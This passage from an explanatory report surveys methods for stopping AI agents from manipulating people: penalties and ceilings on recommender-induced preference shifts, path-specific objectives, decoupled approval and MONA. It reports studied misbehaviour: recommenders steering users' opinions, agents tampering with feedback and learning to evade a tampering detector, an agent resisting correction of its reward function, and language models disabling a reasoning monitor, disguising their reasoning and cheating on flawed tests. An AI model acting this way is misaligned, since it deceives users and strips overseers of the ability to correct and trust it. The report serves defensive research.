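$$\sum_t\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\nu_1-\nu_2)\,(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^\pi+\nu_1\,(x_t^\pi)^\top u_0+\nu_2\,(x_t^\pi)^\top u_t^{\text{rnd}}\big].$$

The penalised recommender thus scores every choice by the person's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have had under random recommendations. The last two scores are forms of the initial reward and natural shifts reward described earlier. Carroll and colleagues gave all three scores equal weight, which corresponds to setting $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ to one third. If $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$ added up to more than 1, the recommender would be rewarded for showing people things they currently dislike.

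### What the simulation found

The researchers tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's preferences against the truth. The users began with preferences around 130° and drifted towards whatever they expected to find most engaging, given what the recommender had been showing them. Users with preferences near 80°, and especially near 270°, chose more predictably, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°, but a recommender trained for long-term engagement drove them towards 270°.

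The data came from 10,000 simulated trajectories, each 10 steps long, of users interacting with earlier recommenders. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of these and held out the other 2,500 to check its predictions. They first trained recommenders on the simulated users without the learned network. Each score below is the total for a trajectory, averaged over 1,000 trajectories.

| Recommender | Score by current preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations | Combined score |
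|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step only, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-term, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next step only, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The long-term recommender without a penalty got the most engagement by showing people things that had no value to them under their original preferences. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to the safe shifts. But the researchers trained the penalised recommenders to maximise the combined score, so its rise from 6.33 to 16.05 mainly shows that the training worked and isn't independent evidence that users were better off.

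The loss of engagement is more informative. Carroll and colleagues call it slight, but engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, about 30%, and a company that sells advertising would probably consider that a substantial loss.

A real platform could not safely train a recommender by trial and error on its users' preferences, so the researchers repeated the training inside the learned network. They then scored the results with both the true simulated users and the network's estimates.

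| Long-term recommender | True combined score | Network's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the true users, no penalty | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| Trained on the true users, with penalty | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| Trained in the network, no penalty | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Trained in the network, with penalty | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender learned from the network, which is promising, but the network's estimates are less reassuring. They understated the problem most for a recommender that was causing it. That recommender was trained in the network without a penalty, and its estimated score was more than double the true one. Most of the error came from the comparison with random recommendations, which the network estimated at 1.48 when the true figure was −1.83.

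The network put both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but it reversed the order of the two penalised ones, placing the one trained inside it higher. Carroll and colleagues emphasise that the network still ranked the recommenders correctly, which is therefore only partly true. The difference between the two penalised recommenders is small, but it could be an early sign of a recommender exploiting the network's errors.

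They also gave the network a wrong formula for how people choose. Its estimates remained fairly accurate, and the mistake made its predictions of clicks worse, which a platform could check. This check can miss some mistakes, since different preferences can sometimes lead to the same clicks. The training data also helped. In half of the trajectories, the earlier recommender had shown the same lists as the random one 80% of the time, and few platforms would have logs like that.

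### A ceiling instead of a fixed weight

A designer who finds it hard to choose a penalty weight can set a limit on the unwanted quantity instead. The agent then maximises its reward subject to $\mathbb{E}[D]\leq\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the ceiling. A common way to train it is to keep the penalty but let its weight, called a *multiplier*, adjust itself:

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\;\lambda+\alpha(\mathbb{E}[D]-\varepsilon)\}.$$

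The step size $\alpha$ controls how fast the weight moves. Suppose the ceiling is 2, the step size is 0.1 and the weight is 0.5. If the measured shift is 5, the weight rises to 0.8. If the shift then falls to 1, the weight drops to 0.7. The penalty becomes stronger while the shift is above the ceiling and weaker once it is below.

*IR3* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with a fixed weight in language models. The researchers reconstructed the reward that a model had learned to pursue and separated out the part that came from tricks such as padding answers. They then penalised that part with a fixed weight or put a ceiling on it, typically 10–20% of its original level. In one test, the gap between the reward used in training and a more trustworthy reward fell from 1.86 to 0.41 with the fixed weight and to 0.45 with the ceiling. The results were similar, so the ceiling's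 advantage was that nobody had to tune the weight. *LWGR* (2026) uses the same kind of multiplier to keep a recommender from doing worse than a reference model.

The designer still has to choose the ceiling. This may be easier than choosing a weight, because a ceiling is in the same units as the change it limits, whereas a weight converts that change into clicks. But a ceiling on the average still allows large effects on a few people. If the average shift among 100 users must not exceed 1, the agent can move one of them by 100 and leave the rest alone.

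A ceiling also ignores how valuable a change is. Krakovna and colleagues preferred a penalty to a strict constraint because a rule against irreversible changes would forbid breaking eggs to make an omelette, however large the reward. A ceiling of zero on influence is the same as the constrained objective, which often leaves an agent with nothing to do.

Automatic adjustment has worked on a large platform. *ACT* (Chang, Wu et al., 2025) describes a system at YouTube that sets minimum levels for secondary measures and regularly searches for the smallest weights that meet them. In a live experiment, the researchers changed the ranking model in a way known to reduce one of these measures. The measure fell by 13.40% with a hand-set weight and by 2.25% with an automatically adjusted one. These measures concerned properties of the videos, which YouTube can record directly. A preference shift has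 to be estimated, so the multiplier would be adjusted using an estimate that may be wrong.

### Welcome changes

In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the reasoning behind the penalty promising but object to using random recommendations to define natural change. People have *meta-preferences*, or preferences about their own preferences. One of the two researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, and so would welcome a preference shift caused by a recommender. Someone else may enjoy a type of film but wish they didn't, and keeping their tastes unchanged would not help them.

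Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could predict how an item would change someone and ask for consent first, much as film ratings warn viewers. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but admit that a recommender might learn to change meta-preferences too.

Carroll and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They claim only that a recommender which stays near natural shifts is unlikely to do much harm, not that those shifts are the best ones, and they accept that the penalty will sometimes count against harmless changes. Ideally, they would compare with a user who could see and consider everything available. As a practical substitute, they used random lists, which remove the recommender's control over what people see but still influence them, as the drift towards 80° in the simulation shows.

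Scoring recommendations only by the user's initial preferences can reward a recommender for keeping people as they are, which is the lock-in described earlier. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this. Adding the score based on random recommendations helps, because the recommender then also gets credit for matching the preferences the user would have developed anyway. But neither score gives credit for an improvement that only good recommendations could produce.

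The designer can address this by adding another safe shift. For educational software, that could be the change a good teacher would produce, like the human-tutor baseline described earlier. The designer would have to judge which teachers are good, but schools already do this.

### Evidence from real users

Nobody appears to have published a test of this penalty on real users. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) studies a related trade-off between getting clicks and limiting harmful content when recommendations change people's interests. Its film-recommendation experiment started from real data but simulated how users responded.

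A field experiment shows that a feed can change opinions. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted political opinions in a conservative direction. Switching the other way had no comparable effect, according to Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026). The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, explains that people kept following the accounts the algorithm had led them to.

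A platform might estimate its baseline, people's natural preferences, by switching off its recommender for some existing users, but what it had shown them before would still affect them. The platform would then count its own past influence as natural. Carroll and colleagues recognised this problem in 2022 and trained a second network to estimate people's initial preferences from their later clicks. A third network then estimated how those preferences would have developed under a different recommender. In simulation, the third network's estimates were somewhat less accurate than the other predictions.

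Another experiment suggests that reducing unwanted influence need not reduce engagement as much as it did in the simulation. Researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five alternative ranking algorithms, which reordered their feeds on three platforms for six months around the 2024 American election. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* gives the main result in its title. People designed these algorithms to be prosocial, so the experiment did not test whether an agent trained with a penalty on predicted preference shifts would find an equally good compromise.

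## Removing the reward that flows through the person

A penalty on preference shifts works only if it outweighs what the agent gains from them, so the designer has to decide how large to make it. The designer could instead remove the gain by computing the agent's return as if the person had developed without the agent's influence. The agent can still change the person, but doing so doesn't increase its return.

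In the earlier example, panda posts got more clicks than cat posts only because they made the user keen on pandas. If the reward counts clicks as if the user's opinion had stayed the same, the recommender shows cat posts, and its designers don't have to decide how bad it is to make someone like pandas.

An agent of this kind finds the best action in a model of the world that its designer has deliberately made inaccurate, then performs that action in the real world. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) describes the general pattern.

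### Computing the corrected return

Farquhar and colleagues call their version a *path-specific objective*, because it counts an action's effects only along chosen paths in a causal influence diagram. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split the state into a delicate part $Z$, such as the user's opinions, and the rest, $S$.
2. Choose a default action $\bar a$, and a policy for the agent's later steps.
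3. Estimate how the delicate part would develop after the default action. Call the result $Z_{\bar a}$.
4. For each action $a$ the agent could take, compute the return with that action's real effects on $S$ but with $Z_{\bar a}$ as the delicate part. Choose the action with the highest result.

An ordinary agent maximises $\mathbb{E}[R(a,Z_a)]$, where $Z_a$ is what the person becomes after action $a$. The corrected agent maximises

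$$\mathbb{E}[R(a,Z_{\bar a})].$$

Subtracting the default action's return, $R(\bar a,Z_{\bar a})$, leaves the part of the action's advantage labelled "earned in other ways" in the earlier diagnosis. In the diagram, the calculation deletes every arrow from the agent's actions or the rest of the state into the person's later opinions. No path then runs from the action through those opinions to the reward, so by the graphical criterion there is no control incentive.

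The designer has to decide what belongs in $Z$. Farquhar and colleagues include things that nobody can acceptably rank, such as political views, and cases where a ranking exists but the law forbids acting on it. For example, a trading agent should not profit by deliberately moving a market price. The designer may also want to keep roles separate, much as judges apply the law without considering the political consequences.

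### Three ways to fill in the person

The third step requires an estimate of something that never happens. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to make it:

| Method | Value used for the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | What it would become if a trusted policy chose the actions | A simulator good enough to run that policy |
| State baseline | What a simple rule predicts from the present state | Knowledge of how the state usually develops |
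| Fixed state | Its present or initial value | A record of that value, and little natural change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and the other two useful approximations. Whichever the designer chooses, the estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation, even indirectly, or it will restore the deleted path. A crude estimate that meets this condition still removes the incentive, but its errors make the agent less useful because the agent plans for someone unlike the real person.

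Bob is a good test. He becomes a conspiracy theorist if the agent shows him the content and recovers if the agent stops. If he starts in his natural state and the default is to do nothing, the agent leaves him alone, as it would under the initial reward.

If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist, the correction doesn't help him. Under his present preferences, showing the content now scores +100 and doing nothing scores −100. The policy baseline predicts that he would recover by the next step, so the agent plans to stop showing it then. But showing the content now keeps him a conspiracy theorist, so at the next step the agent repeats the calculation and makes the same choice. Bob never recovers, even though the agent has no incentive to keep him as he is. The natural shifts reward described earlier avoids this because it sets the baseline once, at the start.

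### The person on the path

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person is standing on the short path, beside a river. The agent can take the long path, take the short path, or push the person into the river.

| Action | If the person is on the path | If the person is in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, and the task ends | Reward 1, and the task ends |
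| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, and the task ends |
| Barge | The person falls in; reward 0 | Nothing happens |

A standard agent barges and then takes the short path, for a total reward of 10. The corrected agent's calculation holds the person's position, which is the delicate state, at its present value. The short path therefore stays blocked in the calculation even if the agent barges, so the agent takes the long path for a reward of 1.

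If the person has already fallen in for some other reason, the fixed value is "in the river", and the agent takes the short path for a reward of 10. The researchers also tested an agent with a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. It sometimes barged by accident and then used the path it had opened, which raised its average reward to 1.43. They count this as a strength because the agent adapts to events it did not plan.

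In a case this simple, the designer could just penalise barging. With a penalty of 11, the standard agent's plan would score −1. The path-specific objective is meant for cases where nobody can write that penalty. It needs care because, unlike a penalty, it gives the agent no reason to avoid harming the person by accident. If the long path risked knocking the person into the river, the corrected agent would ignore that risk, and it would have no reason to pull the person out afterwards.

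### Recommenders that change their own audience

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies the problem in systems that learn to make predictions. A recommender can predict clicks more accurately by learning what its users like, or by ending up with users who are easier to predict. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's inputs caused by the system's own behaviour. A news site can cause one by changing what its readers like, or by driving some of them away.

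An incentive to cause such a shift may exist without affecting what a system learns. For instance, a recommender that learns only from its latest prediction does not learn that today's recommendations make tomorrow's users more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call this incentive *hidden* and show that a routine change to the training method can reveal it.

They used a small game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice:

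| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the present reward but takes 1 from the next. An agent that is supposed to care only about the present should therefore defect, and simple learning algorithms did. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. With large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate even though the reward had not changed, because the copying favoured learners that gave up some present reward to get more later.

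The paper's remedy, *context swapping*, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so another learner gets the benefit of its investment. In the game, this reduced cooperation almost to the level seen without population-based training, although cooperation remained as high as 20% in some runs with small populations.

Context swapping did not work in a simulated news service where users became more interested in whatever topic the recommender showed them, and users who liked their recommendations came back more often. Population-based training made the recommenders more accurate but also made users' interests change faster and further.

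Farquhar and colleagues applied path-specific objectives to the same simulation, with ten types of user and ten types of article. They treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. When choosing which recommenders to copy, they scored each one as if users' interests had developed without its influence.

All three ways of estimating those interests reduced the drift, and the policy baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy stayed about the same, loyalty changed as much as before, and the extra calculation added less than 15% to training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but produced more of it by the end. As a side effect, it made the recommenders more accurate, and in this simulation accurate recommendations show people the same topics repeatedly, which changes their interests.

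The correction removed the extra drift in users' interests that came from rewarding recommenders for changing people, but not the drift that occurs even under random recommendations. These results come from a simulation in which the researchers could read those interests directly and set them to any value, which no real platform can do.

### Reward tampering

Several older methods are special cases of the same calculation. They were developed mainly to address *reward tampering*, in which an agent gains reward by improperly influencing the process that produces it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes two forms. The agent may change the reward function, including by influencing the feedback that people use to update it, or it may give the function false information about the world. An assistant that makes its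 user more inclined to give high ratings is tampering, because it changes how the scoring works. Exploiting a badly written reward without changing the scoring, as a boat does when it circles to hit the same targets, is not tampering.

They illustrate the problem with an agent that should bring diamonds to a goal area. By mistake, its reward function starts out rewarding rocks. The agent can get the function corrected by walking past the user, or change it itself by stepping on certain tiles. A standard agent sets the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

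In *current-reward-function optimisation*, the agent judges every future state by the reward function it has now, so it gains nothing from having a more generous function later. It may still resist correction, though. If it predicts that a corrected function would change its later behaviour, it avoids the user and collects rocks, because its present function rewards them. The designer can prevent this by having the agent plan as if its present function will control all its later actions. The agent then has no reason to avoid or seek a correction, so it walks past the user in the normal course of its work, is corrected, and ends up collecting diamonds.

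A *counterfactual reward* uses the reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy. In the example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there. The agent predicts that the user would then have chosen to reward diamonds, so it collects diamonds. Everitt and colleagues point out two drawbacks. The agent may ignore a real correction that the user would not have made under the safe policy. It also gains from learning more about what the user would have chosen, and might do so by unpleasant means, such as forceful interrogation.

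### Asking about an action the agent did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) considers an assistant that learns from its user's ratings and could influence the user to rate everything highly. Under the paper's solution, *decoupled approval*, the assistant draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one and asks the user to rate the other, and it trains only on that rating.

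Suppose an assistant helps or flatters with equal probability, and the user would rate helping at 6 and flattery at 2. Suppose also that flattery puts the user in a good mood, which raises the next rating by 8, whatever it is about. Under ordinary training, flattery gets 2 + 8 = 10 and helping gets 6. With decoupled approval, the user is in a good mood half the time when rating either action, so both averages rise by 4, to 10 for helping and 6 for flattery.

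The proof generalises this. Write $k$ for the action the user rates, $\delta(s,k)$ for the honest rating in state $s$, and $c$ for the amount by which the agent's conduct has inflated it. A standard training method changes the policy $\pi$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k)+c)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla\log\pi(k\mid s)\big].$$

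Here $\nabla$ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The inflation separates into its own term because it depends on the action taken, which is independent of $k$. The last factor is zero because probabilities add up to 1, so raising some must lower others. On average, therefore, the inflation doesn't affect what the agent learns.

Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where agents collected apples. The distance between two blocks represented the feedback, so an agent could tamper with it by moving a block.

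| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average task reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback the agent could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came from replacing ordinary reward with approval of single steps, which the next section covers. Decoupling reduced tampering from 18% to 6%, the same rate as the agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. Other penalties may fail the way the detector did. It caught nearly all tampering by an agent trained without it, but an agent trained against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

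The ratings in this experiment came from a trained network that knew the task well. People would have to judge actions they never saw carried out, which is harder. The proof also assumes that the agent's conduct inflates every rating equally, which Uesato and colleagues say is too strong for many real settings. If flattery instead raised the user's rating of flattery by 10 and left other ratings unchanged, it would average 2 + 5 = 7 and beat helping at 6. Decoupled approval therefore protects against an assistant that puts people in a generous mood, but perhaps not against one that teaches them to enjoy flattery.

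Farquhar and colleagues fit all of these methods into their scheme:

| Method | Delicate state | What the calculation uses instead |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen preference model | The user's preferences | A model of them learned beforehand |
| Current-reward-function optimisation | The reward function | The function as it is now |
| Counterfactual reward | The reward function | The function the user would have chosen under a safe policy |
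| Decoupled approval | The process that produces the ratings | Its state after a separately drawn action |
| Context swapping | The users | Users whom another learner has influenced |

The last row shows why context swapping is the weakest. The copies of the environment diverge during training, and each learner eventually returns to one it has already influenced, so swapping weakens the incentive without removing it.

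### What the agent can no longer do

Removing the reward that flows through a person also removes the reward for teaching them, persuading them with good arguments, or coordinating with them. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows both the benefit and the drawback of removing this reward in two small games.

In the first example, an agent is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It can defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only that choice decides whether to attack. The agent earns 2 for avoiding an attack and 1 for doing what suits its type, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. The opponent attacks only agents that retreat, so a weak agent pretends to be strong, which earns it 2 instead of the 1 it would get by retreating. When the researchers cut the link from the agent's choice to the opponent's, only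 the reward of 1 still depended on the agent's choice, so the agent learned to act honestly, defending when strong and retreating when weak.

In the second game, the agent is given a number that the other player has to guess, and it earns reward only through that guess. A correct guess usually earns the agent reward, but occasionally a particular wrong guess earns it more. Removing this reward left the agent with nothing to learn from, so it didn't even learn to report the number truthfully.

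Sahbane and colleagues got honest and useful behaviour in both games by using a *shield*, which rejects any new policy it finds deceptive. The shield is more selective because it blocks only false beliefs that the agent intentionally causes. However, it needs a safe starting policy and a workable test for deception. Their test checked every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

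This approach has the same drawback in driving. If the designer of the merging car treated the driver's reaction as delicate and fixed it at "holds speed", the car would keep waiting, like the overly conservative cars in the first section. A courtesy term works better for the driver's reaction. Path-specific objectives are better suited to things like a user's political opinions, which a recommender can leave alone and still do its job. For a tutor, the designer would have to separate the pupil's knowledge, which should change, from things like the pupil's opinion of the tutor.

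### Where the protection can fail

A path-specific objective removes the agent's incentive to influence the delicate state, but the agent can still influence it without one. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the state to be *stable*, meaning that such influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart easily when pressed in the right places but withstands random fumbling.

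They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and others try to influence them from many directions. The field experiment on X described earlier gives some reason to doubt this, because seven weeks of an algorithmic feed shifted people's political opinions. The experiment did not establish whether the algorithm had learned to gain reward from the shift. If it hadn't, political beliefs are less stable than the method requires.

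Farquhar and colleagues describe a case where the correction would fail. Suppose the content that a user finds most interesting, given their present views, also happens to radicalise them. The corrected recommender still shows it, because it scores well for the user as they are now. A penalty on the change itself would cover this case, but it would also penalise changes that people make in response to good arguments or evidence, which is why Krueger and colleagues often prefer to remove the incentive instead. Farquhar and colleagues accept that it is hard to prove a state stable, though one example can prove it unstable.

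The method's other weakness is that it needs a causal model, which experiments alone cannot supply when effects unfold over several steps. Suppose a post keeps someone on the site for longer, and the extra time leads to more clicks and also changes their opinions. The designer wants to count the effect on clicks and ignore the effect on opinions. The calculation must then treat the same person as having stayed longer when it works out their clicks, but not when it works out their opinions. No experiment can put one person in both conditions at once, however many users it includes.

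In a simulator, the designer can set each variable separately. For real users, the designer has to assume how the two effects are related, and the data can't confirm that assumption. The designer also has to draw the right diagram and measure opinions well enough to hold them fixed.

### Language models

In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to a language model's reward model, the network that predicts how people would rate an answer. They train it to give the same score when an irrelevant feature of the answer changes, and report less bias towards long answers and less *sycophancy*, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. This can stop the reward model from learning to favour flattery, but it doesn't address shifts in a user's opinions over a long conversation.

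*Resist and Update* (2026) describes a method that corrects a model while it is answering. A user who disagrees with the model puts pressure on it to give in, but may also have a good point. The method runs the model again on a version of the prompt with the pressure removed, reads the part of its internal activity that determines what it will report, and shifts the original run towards that value. Both versions keep any evidence in the user's message, so the model can still change its answer for a good reason. The paper therefore scores methods on both resisting pressure and responding to evidence, and its own method did better on the two combined than the alternatives it tested. As with any policy baseline, the result depends on the comparison case, which here is a rewritten prompt that should remove all of the pressure and none of the evidence.

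*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) aims to keep an agent from gaining reward by influencing people's power to correct it. The method lets the agent refuse corrections without penalty, then rewards each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did. Accepting and refusing would then earn the same reward, so the method adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an agent can take a direct route to its goal, on which it may be asked to shut down, or make a detour to disable the shutdown signal. In this invented example, the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses to shut down and 5 if it accepts, and the detour is worth 9. If the designer only forbids refusal, the agent takes the detour, because 9 is more than 5. Under Hudson's reward, with a bonus of 0.1, the direct route with acceptance is worth 10.1 and the detour at most 9.1, so the agent takes the direct route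 and shuts down if asked.

Hudson tried this on three language models with programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The models knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When Hudson instructed them to pass the tests and told them they could disable the monitor, they disabled it 73.4% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, the rate was 1.0%, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17.3% to 0.1%.

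The models still cheated on about 92% of the tasks. The transformed goal removed the benefit of evading the monitor but left the faulty reward for passing the tests unchanged. Hudson gave the models this goal only as an instruction, and expects that training them on it would make the behaviour more robust.

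## Limiting how far ahead the agent is optimised

Shortening the optimisation horizon, the number of future steps whose reward counts, works against exploits in which the agent gives up some reward to change a person and then collects more from them later. If the later reward falls beyond the horizon, changing the person only loses the agent reward. Unlike removing the reward the agent gets through its influence on a person, this doesn't require the designer to decide which part of the person to protect or to predict how that part would have developed without the agent.

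The panda posts described earlier are an exploit of this kind. A recommender that counts only the next click shows a cat post, because the user is less likely to click on a first panda post. It shows panda posts only if it also counts later clicks.

Other exploits benefit the agent too quickly for a shorter planning horizon to prevent them. A driver who is cut off brakes almost at once, and the selfish car simulated by Sun and colleagues cut in while planning only one second ahead. A horizon short enough to prevent that would leave the car unable to drive.

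### Three effects of the horizon

Researchers have disagreed about whether a short horizon is safer. Carroll and colleagues, in the paper that introduced Dynamic Reward Markov decision processes, explain the disagreement by separating three effects:

- A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. If a way of persuading someone takes ten steps, an agent trained over nine steps never gets to carry it out.
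- A longer horizon gives influence more time to repay its cost. Under real-time reward, for example, the agent leaves Bob alone unless it plans at least three steps ahead.
- A longer horizon can reveal later harm, provided that the harm eventually lowers the reward.

One of their examples shows all three. An agent can change a person by spending two steps on it, losing 10 points at each. The changed person then gives the agent 9 points at the next step, then 8, and so on down, eventually below zero. An agent that leaves the person alone earns 1 point per step.

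| Horizon (steps) | Total if the agent changes the person | Total if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not possible | 1 |
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

Changing the person increases the agent's reward only at horizons from 6 to 15 steps. Cutting the horizon from 20 steps to 10 as a precaution would therefore create the incentive, while cutting it further to 5 would remove it.

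### When a long horizon leads to influence

Carroll and colleagues also prove that, in a simple class of problems, a long enough horizon always makes influence worthwhile. In these problems, the person has two possible selves, natural ($\theta_N$) and influenced ($\theta_I$), and starts as the natural one. One action permanently turns the natural self into the influenced one. There are finitely many states, chance plays no part, and the agent earns real-time reward.

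Write $\bar r(\pi,s,\theta)$ for the average reward per step that policy $\pi$ earns in the long run, starting from state $s$ and self $\theta$. Let $s_0$ be the starting state and $s'$ the state just after the influence. Suppose that for some policy $\pi$ and some margin $\epsilon>0$,

$$\bar r(\pi,s',\theta_I)-\max_{\pi_0}\bar r(\pi_0,s_0,\theta_N)>\epsilon,$$

where $\pi_0$ ranges over the policies that never influence the person. Then, once the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy influences the person.

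The proof relies on the agent losing reward only once when it influences a user but gaining reward at every later step, so a long enough horizon makes up for any initial loss. For example, if changing a user loses the agent 50 clicks and then brings half a click more each day, the agent breaks even after 100 days and is ahead from then on.

The changed person need only be slightly easier to please, which makes the condition easy to meet. The requirement that the change be permanent is more restrictive. The theorem does not cover Bob, because he recovers when the agent stops, although the arithmetic in his case works the same way. The margin between the two long-run averages also matters. In another of the paper's examples they are equal, and the best choice switches between influence and no influence each time the horizon grows by one step.

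### When a short horizon is worse

Clickbait works in the opposite way, because it gains clicks at once and loses them later. Carroll and colleagues describe a user who clicks on a misleading headline, finds the article poor and loses trust in the service. In a version with invented numbers, a day of ordinary news brings 3 clicks and a day of clickbait brings 5, but after clickbait the user clicks only once a day. A recommender that counts only today's clicks serves clickbait. One that looks two days ahead gets 5 + 1 = 6 clicks if it starts with clickbait, but 3 + 5 = 8 if it serves news today and clickbait tomorrow, so it starts with news. The next day it looks two days ahead again and puts off the clickbait once more.

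This works because the two-day window keeps moving. A recommender that plans towards a fixed last day serves clickbait on that day, when it has no future clicks to lose.

YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and Carroll and colleagues report that the attempt succeeded. They warn that a horizon long enough to remove the incentive for clickbait may also be long enough for a recommender to learn to make users addicted. A designer therefore has to know which kinds of influence are likely in a given system before deciding whether to lengthen or shorten the horizon.

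Even identifying the horizon can be difficult. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, but it chose each one for the highest predicted watch time over the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if the company keeps retraining the predictor on the latest logs, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system ends up behaving like an agent that plans over the whole session. In each round, the retrained predictor estimates how long sessions last under the current recommender, and choosing videos using those estimates improves on that recommender. Repeating these two steps is a standard algorithm for finding the best long-term policy. Real predictions are noisy and users change between rounds, so nobody knows how close actual platforms come to this result. A designer who wants a short horizon should check the period that the metric covers as well as the number of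 steps in the training algorithm.

### An approval reward in place of foresight

A short horizon makes an agent less useful, because good plans also involve giving something up now for a benefit later. *MONA*, a 2025 paper from Google DeepMind, proposes letting an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy that maximises the reward of the present step plus all expected later rewards:

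$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big].$$

Here $T$ is the last step and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount on later rewards. MONA drops the sum and adds an *approval reward*, $r^A$, to the immediate reward, $r^I$:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_{a}\big(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\big).$$

The approval reward is the overseer's prediction of how much a step will improve the prospects for the rest of the task. It must not depend on what happens after the step. It can come from a person, a hand-written rule or a model trained to imitate a person's judgements.

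Suppose a tutoring program chooses an activity, the pupil rates it, and a teacher judges how useful the activity is likely to be. The program can set a hard exercise, offer a game, or praise everything the pupil does. If it keeps up the praise, the pupil eventually stops expecting to be challenged and rates every later session highly.

| Activity | Rating now | Teacher's approval | Later ratings gained | MONA total | Ordinary total |
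|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exercise | 2 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Game | 5 | 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Constant praise | 4 | 1 | 10 | 5 | 15 |

With a short horizon and no approval, the program offers the game. Ordinary training also includes the teacher's approval, but the later ratings outweigh it, so the program praises the pupil. Under MONA, the program sets the exercise. It does so even if the teacher hasn't noticed what the praise does to the pupil's standards, provided the teacher sees no particular reason to recommend praise.

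The paper proves its claim about incentives with the path criterion described earlier. In ordinary training, paths from the agent's action to its total reward run through every later state and reward, $s_i,\dots,s_T$ and $r_i,\dots,r_T$, so the agent has a control incentive on all of them. Under MONA, only the rewards $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$ count for action $a_i$. The agent therefore has a control incentive on those two and on $s_i$, the immediate result of its action, but not on any later state or reward.

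When the overseer is the user, as with many chatbots, the chatbot gains nothing by putting the user in a generous mood for future ratings, because those ratings don't count. It still gains by persuading the user that the present answer is better than it is, since $r^A_i$ is on the list.

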